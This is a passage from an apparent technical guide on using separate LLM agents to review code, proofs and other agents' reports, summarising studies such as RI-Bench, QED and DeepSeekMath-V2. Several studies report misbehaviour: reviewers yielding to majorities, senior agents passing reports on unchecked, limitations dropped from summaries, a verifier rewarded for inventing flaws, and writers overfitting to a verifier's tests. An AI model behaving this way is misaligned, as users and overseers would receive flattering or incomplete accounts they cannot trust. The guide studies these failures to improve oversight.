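Batra and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction. When they swapped the labels on an agent's own answer and a peer's without changing the text, all three of their models leaned towards whichever text was labelled as their own. The models and prompts differed, so a developer can't assume that labels will always push a reviewer the same way, which is a further reason to remove them. The reviewer can still see its first report in the discussion, as long as nothing marks the report as its own.

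### When discussion helps

The experiments so far mostly let copies of one model exchange answers without much guidance. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that a different kind of discussion improved error detection. Two different models and a judge had to decide whether a response from the ReaLMistake collection contained a mistake. Chen and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

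- In a competitive debate, each model defends an assigned verdict and tries to convince the judge.
- In a consensus-seeking debate, the models revise their verdicts until they agree.
- In a collaborative debate, each model adds evidence that the other missed and accepts the other's correct points. It also has to quote its evidence, name possible weaknesses in its own claims and state its confidence. A program checks that the quotes match the source exactly.

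They scored the results with F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model working alone. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking debate scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger one often dropped a correct verdict to reach agreement. Only the collaborative rules beat the stronger model on average, and they also beat repeated answers from one model with the same number of tokens. For at least one pair, though, they only matched the stronger model.

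All three debates were between different models, so mixing models was not enough to make discussion useful. The rules must have mattered too. But Chen and colleagues changed several at once, and the quotations, the checks and the request to cooperate may not have contributed equally. The task was also to judge a whole response rather than list its errors.

A smaller experiment on code review suggests that requiring evidence matters. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a code change and another criticised the review until the two agreed. On 100 changes from SWE-PRBench, this method scored an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer and 0.503 for two separate reviewers. In one case, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in, so the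 bug was dropped from the report.

Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. The critic had to state whether it agreed with a finding, could cite code that contradicted it, or had a concern without such evidence. The reviewer had to answer each concern by citing code that confirmed the bug or ruled it out, and could no longer dismiss the concern with a general remark. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They diagnosed the problem and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, and they tried only one model, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks or models.

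Discussion can also help when the evidence is spread out. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, a single agent often settled on the main clause and missed an exception. Groups sometimes found the exception because their members focused on different provisions. Disagreement among the agents was also a useful sign that a question was difficult, but this sign is lost when a discussion ends in agreement.

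### Three reviewers and the Saturday error

Suppose three reviewers receive the business-day function in separate new sessions, with the review request that lists the requirements. They return these reports:

| Reviewer | Verdict | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | A single Saturday returns 1, because `weekday()` gives 5 and 5 is less than 6 |
| B | Approve | None |
| C | Approve | The function may leave out the end date |

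A is right. C's suspicion is wrong, because the loop runs while `start <= end`.

In a blind vote, none of the reviewers sees the other reports. The function passes by two votes to one, and the Saturday error stays in. A vote on each finding does no better, since neither finding has a second supporter. Majority votes are generally weak at finding errors. If each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of finding an error, at least one of the three will find it in 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of cases, but at least two will find it in only 35%, which is worse than using one reviewer. However, a blind vote leaves A's report intact, so the user can read it and check a Saturday.

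In an open discussion, A reads the approvals from B and C, and they read A's explanation. The explanation is short and easy to check, so B and C may well see the problem and change their verdicts. But A may also decide it misread the requirements, particularly if C writes that the weekend check is standard. If A withdraws its objection, the user receives three approvals and has no reason to suspect that anyone objected.

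If agents must answer every objection, the number of approvals does not matter. B has to answer A's finding by tracing the function for a single Saturday, and "The weekend logic looks fine" would not count. B gets 1, but the requirements call for 0, so the objection stands. A has to answer C's suspicion the same way. It traces the function with the same Monday as start and end date and gets 1, which is correct. This closes C's objection, and the user receives one finding, with a date that shows the error.

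The rule can't help if no reviewer notices the Saturday error. It can also fail if B traces the function wrongly and appears to refute A's finding, so the user should still run the function on a Saturday.

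## Review by an agent that decides on other agents' reports

Reviewers of the business-day function can report to an agent that decides on their findings, instead of discussing the function with one another. In this common arrangement, a *senior agent* splits a task into parts, gives each part to a *subagent* in its own session, and turns the reports into one answer. When the task is a review, the senior agent may accept a finding, reject it or combine it with others. The user usually reads only the senior agent's answer. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), subagents generally don't see the whole task, so they can't easily notice when the senior agent goes wrong.

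A senior agent adds little if it *ratifies* the reports, meaning it passes them on without weighing them. This is hard to detect from its answer. Suppose three subagents correctly reject the business-day function. The senior agent will reject it too, whether it traces the code for a Saturday or only counts the rejections, and it can write a convincing explanation either way.

### Changing the reports but not the case

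*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a test of whether an agent uses judgement or just counts votes when it decides on other agents' reports. RI stands for "role integrity", the paper's term for whether an agent carries out the duties of its role when it uses material from the agents below it. The test keeps each case the same and changes only the reports. If most votes are on one side and the detailed arguments are on the other, an agent that counts votes and one that weighs arguments should reach different decisions.

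They took their cases from three institutions that give the senior role a clear duty:

- Weighing: at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair has to judge the strength of the reviewers' arguments.
- Verifying: a judge at the US Supreme Court has to check the lawyers' statements against the record.
- Relaying: the chair of a UK parliamentary committee has to report the witnesses' evidence together with the limits they placed on it.

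Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. One prompt gave only the role and the task, and another added a list of duties, such as judging arguments by their quality instead of counting votes. The models could open the files in any order. In the median episode they opened all of them, so unread files are unlikely to explain most of the results.

### Following a majority of generic reviews

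The first version of the conference test kept the real votes on 119 papers on which reviewers had split three to one. Xie and colleagues had a model write new reviews and varied which side had the detailed ones. With the short prompt, the decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. The models may have been counting votes, but they could also have reached the same answer from the paper itself, because the majority usually agreed with the conference's real decision.

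They therefore constructed the votes for another 118 papers, using specific reviews that cited the paper's content and generic reviews that followed a template. In the control version, three specific reviews argued for the conference's real decision and one generic review argued against it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews argued against the real decision and one specific review argued for it.

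With the short prompt, the models followed the generic majority in 48% of the adversarial cases, with individual models ranging from 20% to 71%. Listing the duties reduced the overall rate to 28%.

Some of these decisions may have reflected the model's own opinion of the paper. To check this, Xie and colleagues also gave each model the paper without the reviews or the authors' reply. The "paper alone" columns show how often the model then disagreed with the conference's decision. An agent that ignored the reviews would side with the generic majority at about that rate. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded figures.

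| Model | Followed majority, short prompt | Paper alone, short prompt | Gap | Followed majority, duties listed | Paper alone, duties listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 19% | 23% | -3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | +16 | 25% | 43% | -19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | +8 | 30% | 40% | -10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | +14 | 36% | 42% | -7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | +47 | 33% | 24% | +9 |
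| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | +14 | 23% | 23% | -1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | +24 | 27% | 44% | -18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | +17 | 29% | 30% | 0 |
| All models | 48% | 31% | +17 | 28% | 34% | -6 |

With the short prompt, the models' own disagreement with the conference would therefore produce about two thirds of the apparent deference by itself. GLM-5.3 is the clearest exception, since it disagreed with the conference on a quarter of the papers but followed the generic majority on 71%.

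Claude Opus 5 evidently used the reviews, even though its gap was zero. It agreed with the conference on about 80% of the papers when it saw only the paper, and on 98% when three specific reviews supported the conference's decision. On 22 of the 118 papers, it made the conference's decision in the control version and the opposite one in the adversarial version, and it never did the reverse. However, three generic reviews didn't push it further from the conference's decision than its own reading of the paper did.

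### Votes, arguments and the size of the majority

The two versions differ in the scores, the direction of the arguments and the level of detail, so Xie and colleagues ran further controls. With the short prompt, removing every numerical score lowered the rate of following the majority by only 3 points, so the models were responding more to the reviews' arguments than to their scores.

When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, the models leaned towards the specific side whichever way it argued. When the specific reviews argued against the conference's decision, the models disagreed with that decision on 51% of papers, compared with 31% when they saw only the paper. The models followed the generic side more often as its majority grew. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, they followed it 28% of the time when generic reviews outnumbered specific ones by two to one, 53%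 at three to one and 62% at four to one.

A large majority may also rest on a single mistake. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that subagents can inherit the same wrong source and all repeat its error.

Listing the duties also had a drawback. In the control version, where the majority had the detailed arguments, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%, and from 99% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models seem to have become less likely to agree with majorities in general.

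How often following the generic majority was a mistake is also uncertain, because the conference's decision is only a reference point and a specific review can still be wrong. In a small pilot, two annotators with machine-learning expertise checked points from the reviews of four papers. They rated 13 and 11 of the lone dissenter's 16 points accurate, compared with 10 and 5 of one majority reviewer's 16. But when they judged each side as a whole, one annotator found the majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle the question, but the 48% is better read as a measure of sensitivity to the majority than as an error rate.

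### A second senior agent that rarely disagrees

In the conference test, an area chair agent wrote a recommendation. A program chair agent then read it along with the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, and made the final decision. With the short prompt, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. With a prompt that listed the duties, including overriding a recommendation based only on a vote count, it agreed in 891 of 939. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounted for 28 of those 48 disagreements.

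The second level therefore changed very little. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, or it might have reached the same decision on its own, since it read the same evidence and appears to have run on the same model. Xie and colleagues did not test the program chair without the area chair's recommendation. Either explanation gives developers a reason to doubt that a second senior agent of this kind adds much protection.

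### A false statement that the record contradicts

In the court test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false procedural fact, usually about what the lower court had decided, into one side's arguments but gave the judge a correct record. Of 3,832 rulings, 111 (2.9%) adopted the false fact, and three of the eight models produced 81 of those 111.

This is encouraging for claims that a senior agent can check, such as a subagent's statement that all tests passed. However, the judge was instructed to begin by stating what the lower court had held, which drew attention directly to most of the planted errors. The models may also have remembered the cases from training. A senior agent that isn't told to look up the test results might do worse. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of senior agents that receive unsafe advice, an independent check reduced adoption of the unsafe claim from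 63.8% to 34.9%.

The judges rarely said that a lawyer had been wrong. With the short prompt, 86% of rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning the false one, and 9% named the error and rejected it. Listing the duties raised the share that named and rejected the error to 25%, and to 84% for Claude Opus 5. A user deciding whether to trust the rest of a subagent's report needs to know that the subagent made a mistake, and a silent correction hides this.

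### Limits that disappear from the report

For the parliamentary test, Xie and colleagues took one claim from each of two witnesses in 120 inquiries and added two limitations to each claim, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. They counted how often the chair's report cited a claim without either limitation. With the short prompt, the chair's reports omitted both limitations for 47% of cited claims, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Listing the duties reduced the overall rate to 33%, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did not improve.

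The prompt with the duties also led the models to cite more claims, which could have changed the rate by itself. Xie and colleagues therefore looked only at the 723 claims that the models cited under both prompts, and the rate still fell from 46% to 33%. The models restored limitations to 139 of these claims and dropped them from 51 others.

These figures leave out claims that the report didn't cite at all, which made up more than half of the claims with the short prompt. They also count a claim as preserved even if the report kept only one of its two limitations.

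A code review can lose information in the same way. A subagent might write that the business-day function handles ordinary weeks correctly, but add that it tested only dates from Monday to Friday. If the senior agent shortens this to "handles ordinary weeks correctly", the user has no reason to test a Saturday.

Review by a senior agent can make reports more tentative. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of equals with teams whose manager could send work back. The managed teams' reports were the same length but used 53% more words such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts did not differ measurably from the other teams' reports, so the extra hedging seems to have come from the revisions. Reports scored an average of 0.14 points lower for clarity for each time a manager sent them back, although managers may have returned weaker reports more often.

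### How reliable the scores are

A program could read the conference decisions directly from the models' output. Xie and colleagues relied mainly on Gemini 3.8 Flash to label the rulings and parliamentary reports, and required it to support each label with a quotation. Three people then labelled 100 rulings and 100 reports without knowing which model had written them or how Gemini had labelled them.

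The human labels support the low figure for false facts. The majority of annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 adoptions Gemini reported in the sample, and found none that it had missed. The figure for lost limitations is much less certain. Of the sampled claims that the reports cited, one annotator judged that 14% had lost both limitations, while another judged that 85% had. Scores from the same reader can still be used to compare models, but the 20% to 65% range is not a precise measure of how much evidence senior agents lose. Under one annotator's labels, listing the duties made no difference in either setting.

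Xie and colleagues combine the three tests into one score, the average share of cases in which the model avoided the failure. With the short prompt, the score ranged from 0.55 for GLM-5.3 to 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index, so a more capable model won't necessarily handle reports better. The average gives equal weight to three very different failures, so the individual results are more useful.

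All the reports were fixed texts, so a senior agent could not ask a subagent for clarification. Xie and colleagues also did not test the same material coming from agents of equal rank. They therefore accept that their results do not show that the hierarchy caused the failures.

### A verifier and a director that rejected nothing

An earlier pilot, reported in *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), tested a hierarchy on code and documents. It used three of the artifacts with planted errors from the previous experiments. A worker listed the errors in each artifact, a verifier read each finding with its reasoning and confirmed or rejected it, and a director made the final decision on the confirmed findings. Claude Opus 4.6 played all three roles.

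The verifier confirmed all 15 of the worker's findings and the director accepted them all, so F1 was 32.9% at every stage. Song attributes this agreement to sycophancy and concludes that verification works only if each stage judges without seeing earlier conclusions.

The pilot covered only three artifacts and one model, which is far too few to support that conclusion. It also never had a verifier judge an artifact before seeing the worker's findings. The F1 score implies that only about five of the findings matched planted errors. Some of the other ten may have been real flaws that nobody had planted, and the verifier would have been right to confirm those. In SWR-Bench, F1 improved when a model read several reviews of a code change and kept the valid points, which is also evidence against the general rule.

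The paper also relies on the advantage for new sessions that Song's later corrections greatly reduced. Song does not rely on the conclusions of the pilot's paper in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and notes that it has not been peer reviewed.

### Recording a verdict before reading the reports

A developer can make ratification easier to detect by having the senior agent record its own verdict before it reads the reports. This recommendation is an inference from the paper-only control in RI-Bench, in which models decided without seeing the reviews. Their decisions made it possible to estimate how much the reviews changed the models' decisions. But the models in that control never went on to read the reviews, and no study seems to have tested the full procedure with a senior agent.

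The closest test is the experiment by Ni and Zou in which three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the agent being tested read their answers before giving any of its own. The table shows how often it then gave the same wrong answer.

| Model | Own earlier answer visible | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 43% |
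| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 60% |

Only Llama gave in less often without the first answer, as in the version that hid it. The other agents were equals, the wording differed slightly between versions, and the test included only questions the agent had first answered correctly. The test therefore can't show how often an early verdict would make a senior agent reject a good report.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) warns that agents sometimes settle on one interpretation early and don't revise it when they should. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured a trade-off between resisting wrong answers and accepting correct ones in 23 open models. On a broad multiple-choice test, the strongest existing method for resisting wrong answers from other agents helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right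 answers, but it also made them accept 15.3 points fewer correct answers when they had been wrong.

Working through the question before answering helped on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can derive the answer. The models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. On subjects that depend on recall, neither figure changed clearly. The models had already seen the other agents' answers before this reasoning, so the experiment does not test whether the order of these steps matters. It suggests that the first verdict should contain work that the senior agent can check, such as a trace of the code, not just "approve" or "reject".

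The developer should save the senior agent's first verdict, as with reviewers in a discussion. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents had to identify the faulty part of a system, found that reading a summary of the others' suspicions led many agents to keep their original answer and add a part that wasn't faulty. For one model, this happened in 82% of the votes on one of the systems. A senior agent could make its verdict less precise in the same way while appearing to stand by it.

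For the business-day function, the procedure might be:

1. Give the senior agent the function and the requirements, but not the reports. Ask for a verdict and a trace of the code for a full week and for a single Saturday.
2. Save the verdict where the senior agent can't change it.
3. Give it the reports, and ask it to check each finding against the code and to keep any limits the subagents stated.
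4. If its final verdict differs from the first, ask which piece of evidence changed it.
5. Show the user both verdicts and any findings the senior agent rejected.

The program should withhold the reports during the first step, because the senior agent can easily ignore an instruction to decide first if it can already read them. The senior agent also has to do its own review, which may be too much work for a large repository. In that case, the developer could limit its review to the parts where a mistake would do serious harm.

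The user can compare the senior agent's two verdicts and check the reason for any change. Suppose the agent first approves the function, then rejects it because a subagent showed that it returns 1 for a single Saturday. The user can confirm that evidence by running the function. If the agent instead starts with a correct rejection, then approves the function because two of the three subagents did, the user can see that it followed the majority.

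## Writer and reviewer roles in working systems

Developers who build systems for long tasks, such as proving theorems or changing software, often assign writing and reviewing to separate agents. Some did so after watching a model approve its own mistakes. Their observations come from harder and more realistic work than most experiments, but they are weaker evidence about the separation itself. Many are anecdotes, without counts or comparisons. Others come from ablations, in which the developers remove one part of the system and measure what changes. None of the systems below has a controlled result, which would require the same reviewer to check the same work with and without the session that produced it.

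### Proofs that a model wrote and then accepted

QED is an open-source system that tries to prove theorems nobody has proved. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that a single session acting as both prover and verifier tended to accept its own flawed proofs. They call this context contamination, because the verifier still had the prover's reasoning in its context. Separate calls to the same model kept that reasoning out, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. Both observations are anecdotal, and the paper gives no failure rates for either arrangement, so it is unclear how much the separate calls helped.

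*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at the Chinese company DeepSeek. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This is another anecdote without figures. The developers had also trained the verifier to find flaws, so it had that advantage as well as a different context.

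*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research. Feng and colleagues noticed that when they separated a model's final output from its thinking and added well-chosen prompts, the model recognised flaws it had previously overlooked. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of thought may act as misleading support that makes a wrong solution look more probable. The second explanation would be a reason to keep the writer's reasoning out of a review. But they introduced the separation and the prompts together, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

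### How QED checks a proof

QED's verifiers receive the problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or its intermediate attempts. They start with the foundations:

- They compare the claim in the proof with the original problem word by word, because provers sometimes add an assumption or weaken the conclusion.
- They check that the proof covers every part of the problem.
- They look up each citation and confirm that the source contains the theorem as stated.
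- They check that the smaller claims in the proof add up to the main one.
- They apply any extra rules from human experts.

Only a proof that passes all the earlier checks has every logical step checked. The prover must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. Without this rule, models gave too much detail on easy steps and glossed over the hard ones with words like "clearly". If a proof fails, the next attempt starts from the old proof and the verifiers' reports.

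An and colleagues tried QED on 18 research projects and solved five. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That is a good record, but the sample is small. If 16% of the verifier's approvals were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The results also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

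QED can mix models from different developers, but in each of the five successes, the prover and the verifier came from the same developer. Separate calls to a single model had missed subtle flaws in the early attempts, so the detailed checks probably explain much of the success, although newer models may have helped too.

An and colleagues ran small ablations on two probability problems. Without the rule about marking hard steps, the prover wrote out the easier half of the argument and only sketched the harder half. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem from unpublished notes. They did not test the prover and the verifier together in one session.

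### Training a model to criticise its own proof

Shao and colleagues responded to the problem by training the writer to assess itself. They first trained a verifier to match experts' scores, which were 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. But the verifier could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it invented the flaws. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed. After they added its feedback to the verifier's training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave these scores, so they may be too favourable.

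The writer then learned to produce a proof followed by its own assessment. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

```
0.76 × proof score
+ 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × quality of assessment
```

Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, so its score is 0. The model earns nothing if it claims a perfect score, but it earns 0.24 if it gives itself 0 and explains the flaw well. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting a mistake, and gains more by fixing it before it finishes.

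The training seems to have worked. When the model made 32 attempts at each problem, the attempts it rated highest were much better than the average attempt. The model was rating its own proofs, which suggests that training can overcome at least some of the leniency without a separate reviewer. Tsui's training on corrections had also suggested this. However, Shao and colleagues judged these attempts with their own verifier, which shares much of its training with the writer. They also didn't test whether the trained model would judge the same proofs more strictly in a new session.

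For the hardest problems, the model that wrote the proofs still checked each one many times, and the search ended early only when a proof passed all 64 checks. Repetition helps if each check has some chance of catching a flaw. If that chance is 5%, at least one of 64 independent checks will catch the flaw 96% of the time. If the model lacks the knowledge needed to detect the flaw, all 64 checks will miss it. Human experts judged that the final proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

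### Flawed proofs that passed a separate check

Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which work in turn until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems from a list of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these, and they found fundamental flaws in 137.

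The verifier therefore passed a flawed solution on about one in five of the 700 problems. This count comes from a single system, so it doesn't show whether the verifier would have done better or worse with the generator's reasoning in its context. The problems also make the verifier look unreliable, because almost every attempt at an open problem fails, so even a fairly reliable verifier can approve more wrong solutions than right ones.

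The other 63 solutions were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 relied on unintended readings that often made the problem trivial. A word-by-word comparison like QED's could miss the difference, because the published wording may allow the trivial reading. The verifier would need information about what Erdős intended.

Aletheia did better with newer models on *FirstProof*, a set of ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. In each of two runs it answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other.

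In what they call an ablation, Feng and colleagues also compared Aletheia with Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, using the same underlying model. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended, with about twice the computation. The choice of problems favours Aletheia, which had already solved all 13. The systems also differ in more than the separate verifier, because Aletheia revises its solutions and relies heavily on web search.

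OSVerify, a later system, has one agent propose errors in a proof and another validate them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a single anecdote, and Liu helped to develop the systems he describes, but it suggests that how a developer organises a review can matter more than how new the model is or how many rounds of review it does.

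All of these verifiers are language models. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes their approval from formal proof checking, in which a program checks a proof written in a formal language. A formal checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

### Separate histories for prover and verifier

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) comes closest to an ablation of the separation between writer and reviewer. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five claims. A verifier with its own conversation history sees the answer, the claims and a short explanation, but not the prover's internal reasoning. It can accept or reject the answer, or challenge the weakest claim. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and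 the prover never changed it. Otherwise, the system withholds the answer.

The main test used 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. For comparison, Sonnet also played both roles within one response. When it did, it at first accepted every answer. Sedoc and colleagues then required at least one challenge, and the table shows the results with that rule, along with a version in which the separate verifier had to start with a challenge. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

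| Arrangement | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One response, both roles, challenge required | 22 of 42 | 52 of 156 |
| Separate verifier | 22 of 46 | 24 of 152 |
| Separate verifier, challenge required | 27 of 40 | 42 of 158 |

Once Sonnet had to challenge its own answers, it was not especially lenient. It withheld about half of its wrong answers, as the ordinary separate verifier did. But it had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, and also withheld a third of its right answers.

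Sedoc and colleagues measure this as the accuracy of the reported answers minus that of the withheld ones. When both arrangements required a challenge, the difference was 13.6 points for the single response and 29.1 for the separate verifier. The comparison is too small to be sure that the separate verifier does better. The gap between the two is 15.5 points, with a standard error of about 9 points if the runs are treated as independent.

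The version with the separate verifier also used a different model for verification and averaged about six calls per question instead of one. To isolate the effect of the history, Sedoc and colleagues would have needed Sonnet to verify its own answers in a separate session with a similar amount of computation.

A separate history did not help when the verifier lacked the knowledge to judge the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the answers Haiku accepted were 7.1 points less accurate than those the system withheld. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, which also kept separate histories, the accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the withheld ones.

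### Checking the output without seeing the code

A reviewer can also work without the code. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes instructions for a task, called skills, and uses them to produce output files. To avoid confirmation bias, the system gives the checking to a new session that can open those files but does not receive the first agent's conversation, reasoning or code.

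The verifier works out what the output should contain from the input files, the task's rules and outside sources. It then writes tests, and a program runs them. Such a verifier would work out that a full week has 5 business days and notice a 6 in the output, without reading the `< 6` in the code that caused the error. In later rounds it keeps its earlier tests and the list of failures, so only the first round is completely fresh.

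Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions with hidden tests on 84 tasks. The verifier approved 58 outputs, but only 33 of them passed the hidden tests. It caught 18 of the 43 outputs that failed. In 12 of the 25 wrong approvals, the output passed most of the hidden tests. In others, it had the right format but the wrong numbers. The verifier was independent of the work it checked, but it could not always determine which values to expect.

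Yan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the verifier on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, using Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 74.5% with skills written without the verifier or web research, and adding the verifier raised the score to 80.8%. However, the model scored 81.6% with no skills, so the verifier seems mainly to have repaired the damage done by poor skills. With both the verifier and web research, the score was 82.7%. The study did not test a verifier that could read the conversation, so the gain doesn't show whether isolating the verifier from the conversation helped.

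The full system's score fell from 82.7% with up to three rounds of checking to 78.0% with up to ten, a drop that Yan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The writer received the failed tests after each round, so it could learn to satisfy those tests without improving at the task. Developers who send a reviewer's findings back to the writer may have the same problem, even if the two work in separate sessions.

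### Code Review at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a review service for Claude Code in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel when a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. The agents then check the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change.

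After the company introduced the service, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect. These are the company's own counts, and they suggest the service gives engineers useful comments they weren't getting before.

These figures do not measure the effect of a new session, because nobody ran the same agents inside the production sessions for comparison. The earlier figure comes from a period when many pull requests got only a quick skim, by Anthropic's account, so the increase also reflects the extra agents, checking and time spent on each change. A same-session reviewer that looked at every pull request might have raised the share too.

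The figures also count only comments, so they don't measure how many bugs the reviewers missed. The 1% is not quite a false alarm rate, because an engineer who never looks closely at a finding won't mark it as incorrect. The service commented on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50, so a shift towards larger changes would by itself raise the overall share of pull requests that receive comments.

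In one anecdote from Anthropic, the service flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication in a production system. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. In another, the service found an older bug in code next to the change, which was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Both anecdotes show that the service can catch serious bugs, but a reviewer with access to the session that produced the change might have caught them too.

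### When a separate reviewer is worth the cost

UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides on working with coding agents, recommends giving the reviewer the code change without the builder's account of it. The slides warn that a new context is "not automatically smarter". They advise developers to pass original files between agents instead of summaries, because summaries lose links, qualifications and open questions first. This is teaching advice rather than experimental evidence, though it fits what Xie and colleagues measured when limitations were lost from senior agents' reports.

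The slides suggest that another review is worth paying for when the chance that the reviewer will find something new, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the price of the review. Anthropic puts the average price of its service at $15 to $25. If a $20 review has a 10% chance of finding a bug that nobody else would catch, it pays for itself only when missing that bug would cost more than $200. A bug in a payment system could easily cost that much, but a delivery estimate that is one day out probably wouldn't.

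## How to test a review setup before relying on it

How often a separate reviewer catches errors that would otherwise get through depends on a team's own models, artifacts and mistakes. The team can measure it with a controlled test:

1. Decide how large a difference would change the choice of setup.
2. Collect sound and flawed artifacts that the reviewing model has produced.
3. Review each artifact with and without the production conversation, and with and without the original request.
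4. Give every arrangement the same number of calls, and repeat each review.
5. Score the findings without knowing which arrangement produced them.
6. Compare the arrangements artifact by artifact.

The first step is to decide how large a difference between two review setups would matter. The team has to do this before seeing any results, because once it has seen a 2-point gap, it can easily persuade itself that 2 points matter. Setting this margin in advance also lets the team conclude that two setups are about equally good if the confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely within the margin. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough to support that conclusion.

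### Artifacts with known errors

The artifacts should come from the reviewing model because Khullar and colleagues found that a reviewer can be lenient with its own work even when it is strict with everyone else's. For code, the team can give the model tasks with hidden tests, run those tests on its programs, and keep both the programs that pass and those that fail. The failing programs then contain errors the model actually made. However, a failed test shows only that something is wrong, so these programs are better for testing verdicts than for counting errors.

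To measure recall, the team also needs planted errors. It can take a correct program and make a small change, such as turning `< 5` into `< 6` in the business-day function. The changed program has to replace the original in the model's own turn, or the reviewer could find the error by comparing the two versions. If the reviewer catches the planted errors but approves many of the programs that failed their tests, the planted errors were probably too easy or too unlike the model's own.

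At least a third of the artifacts should be sound, and someone should check those by hand, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose one reviewer rejects 45 of 50 flawed programs and 40 of 50 sound ones, while another rejects 35 of the flawed programs and 5 of the sound ones. The first has higher recall, but its d′, which measures how well a reviewer separates flawed work from sound work, is 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the second.

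The ReaLMistake dataset contains 649 flawed responses and 251 correct ones. Song found that replacing one of two same-model checks with a check by another model raised recall on GPT-4's responses and lowered it on Llama 2's. False alarms rose and fell with recall, so the second model may have changed how strict the review was without making it better at finding errors.

### Separating the conversation from the request

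A new session usually removes both the conversation that produced the work and the original request. Testing the reviewer with both, with neither, and with each alone separates their effects. The detection rates below are invented.

| | Request visible | Request hidden |
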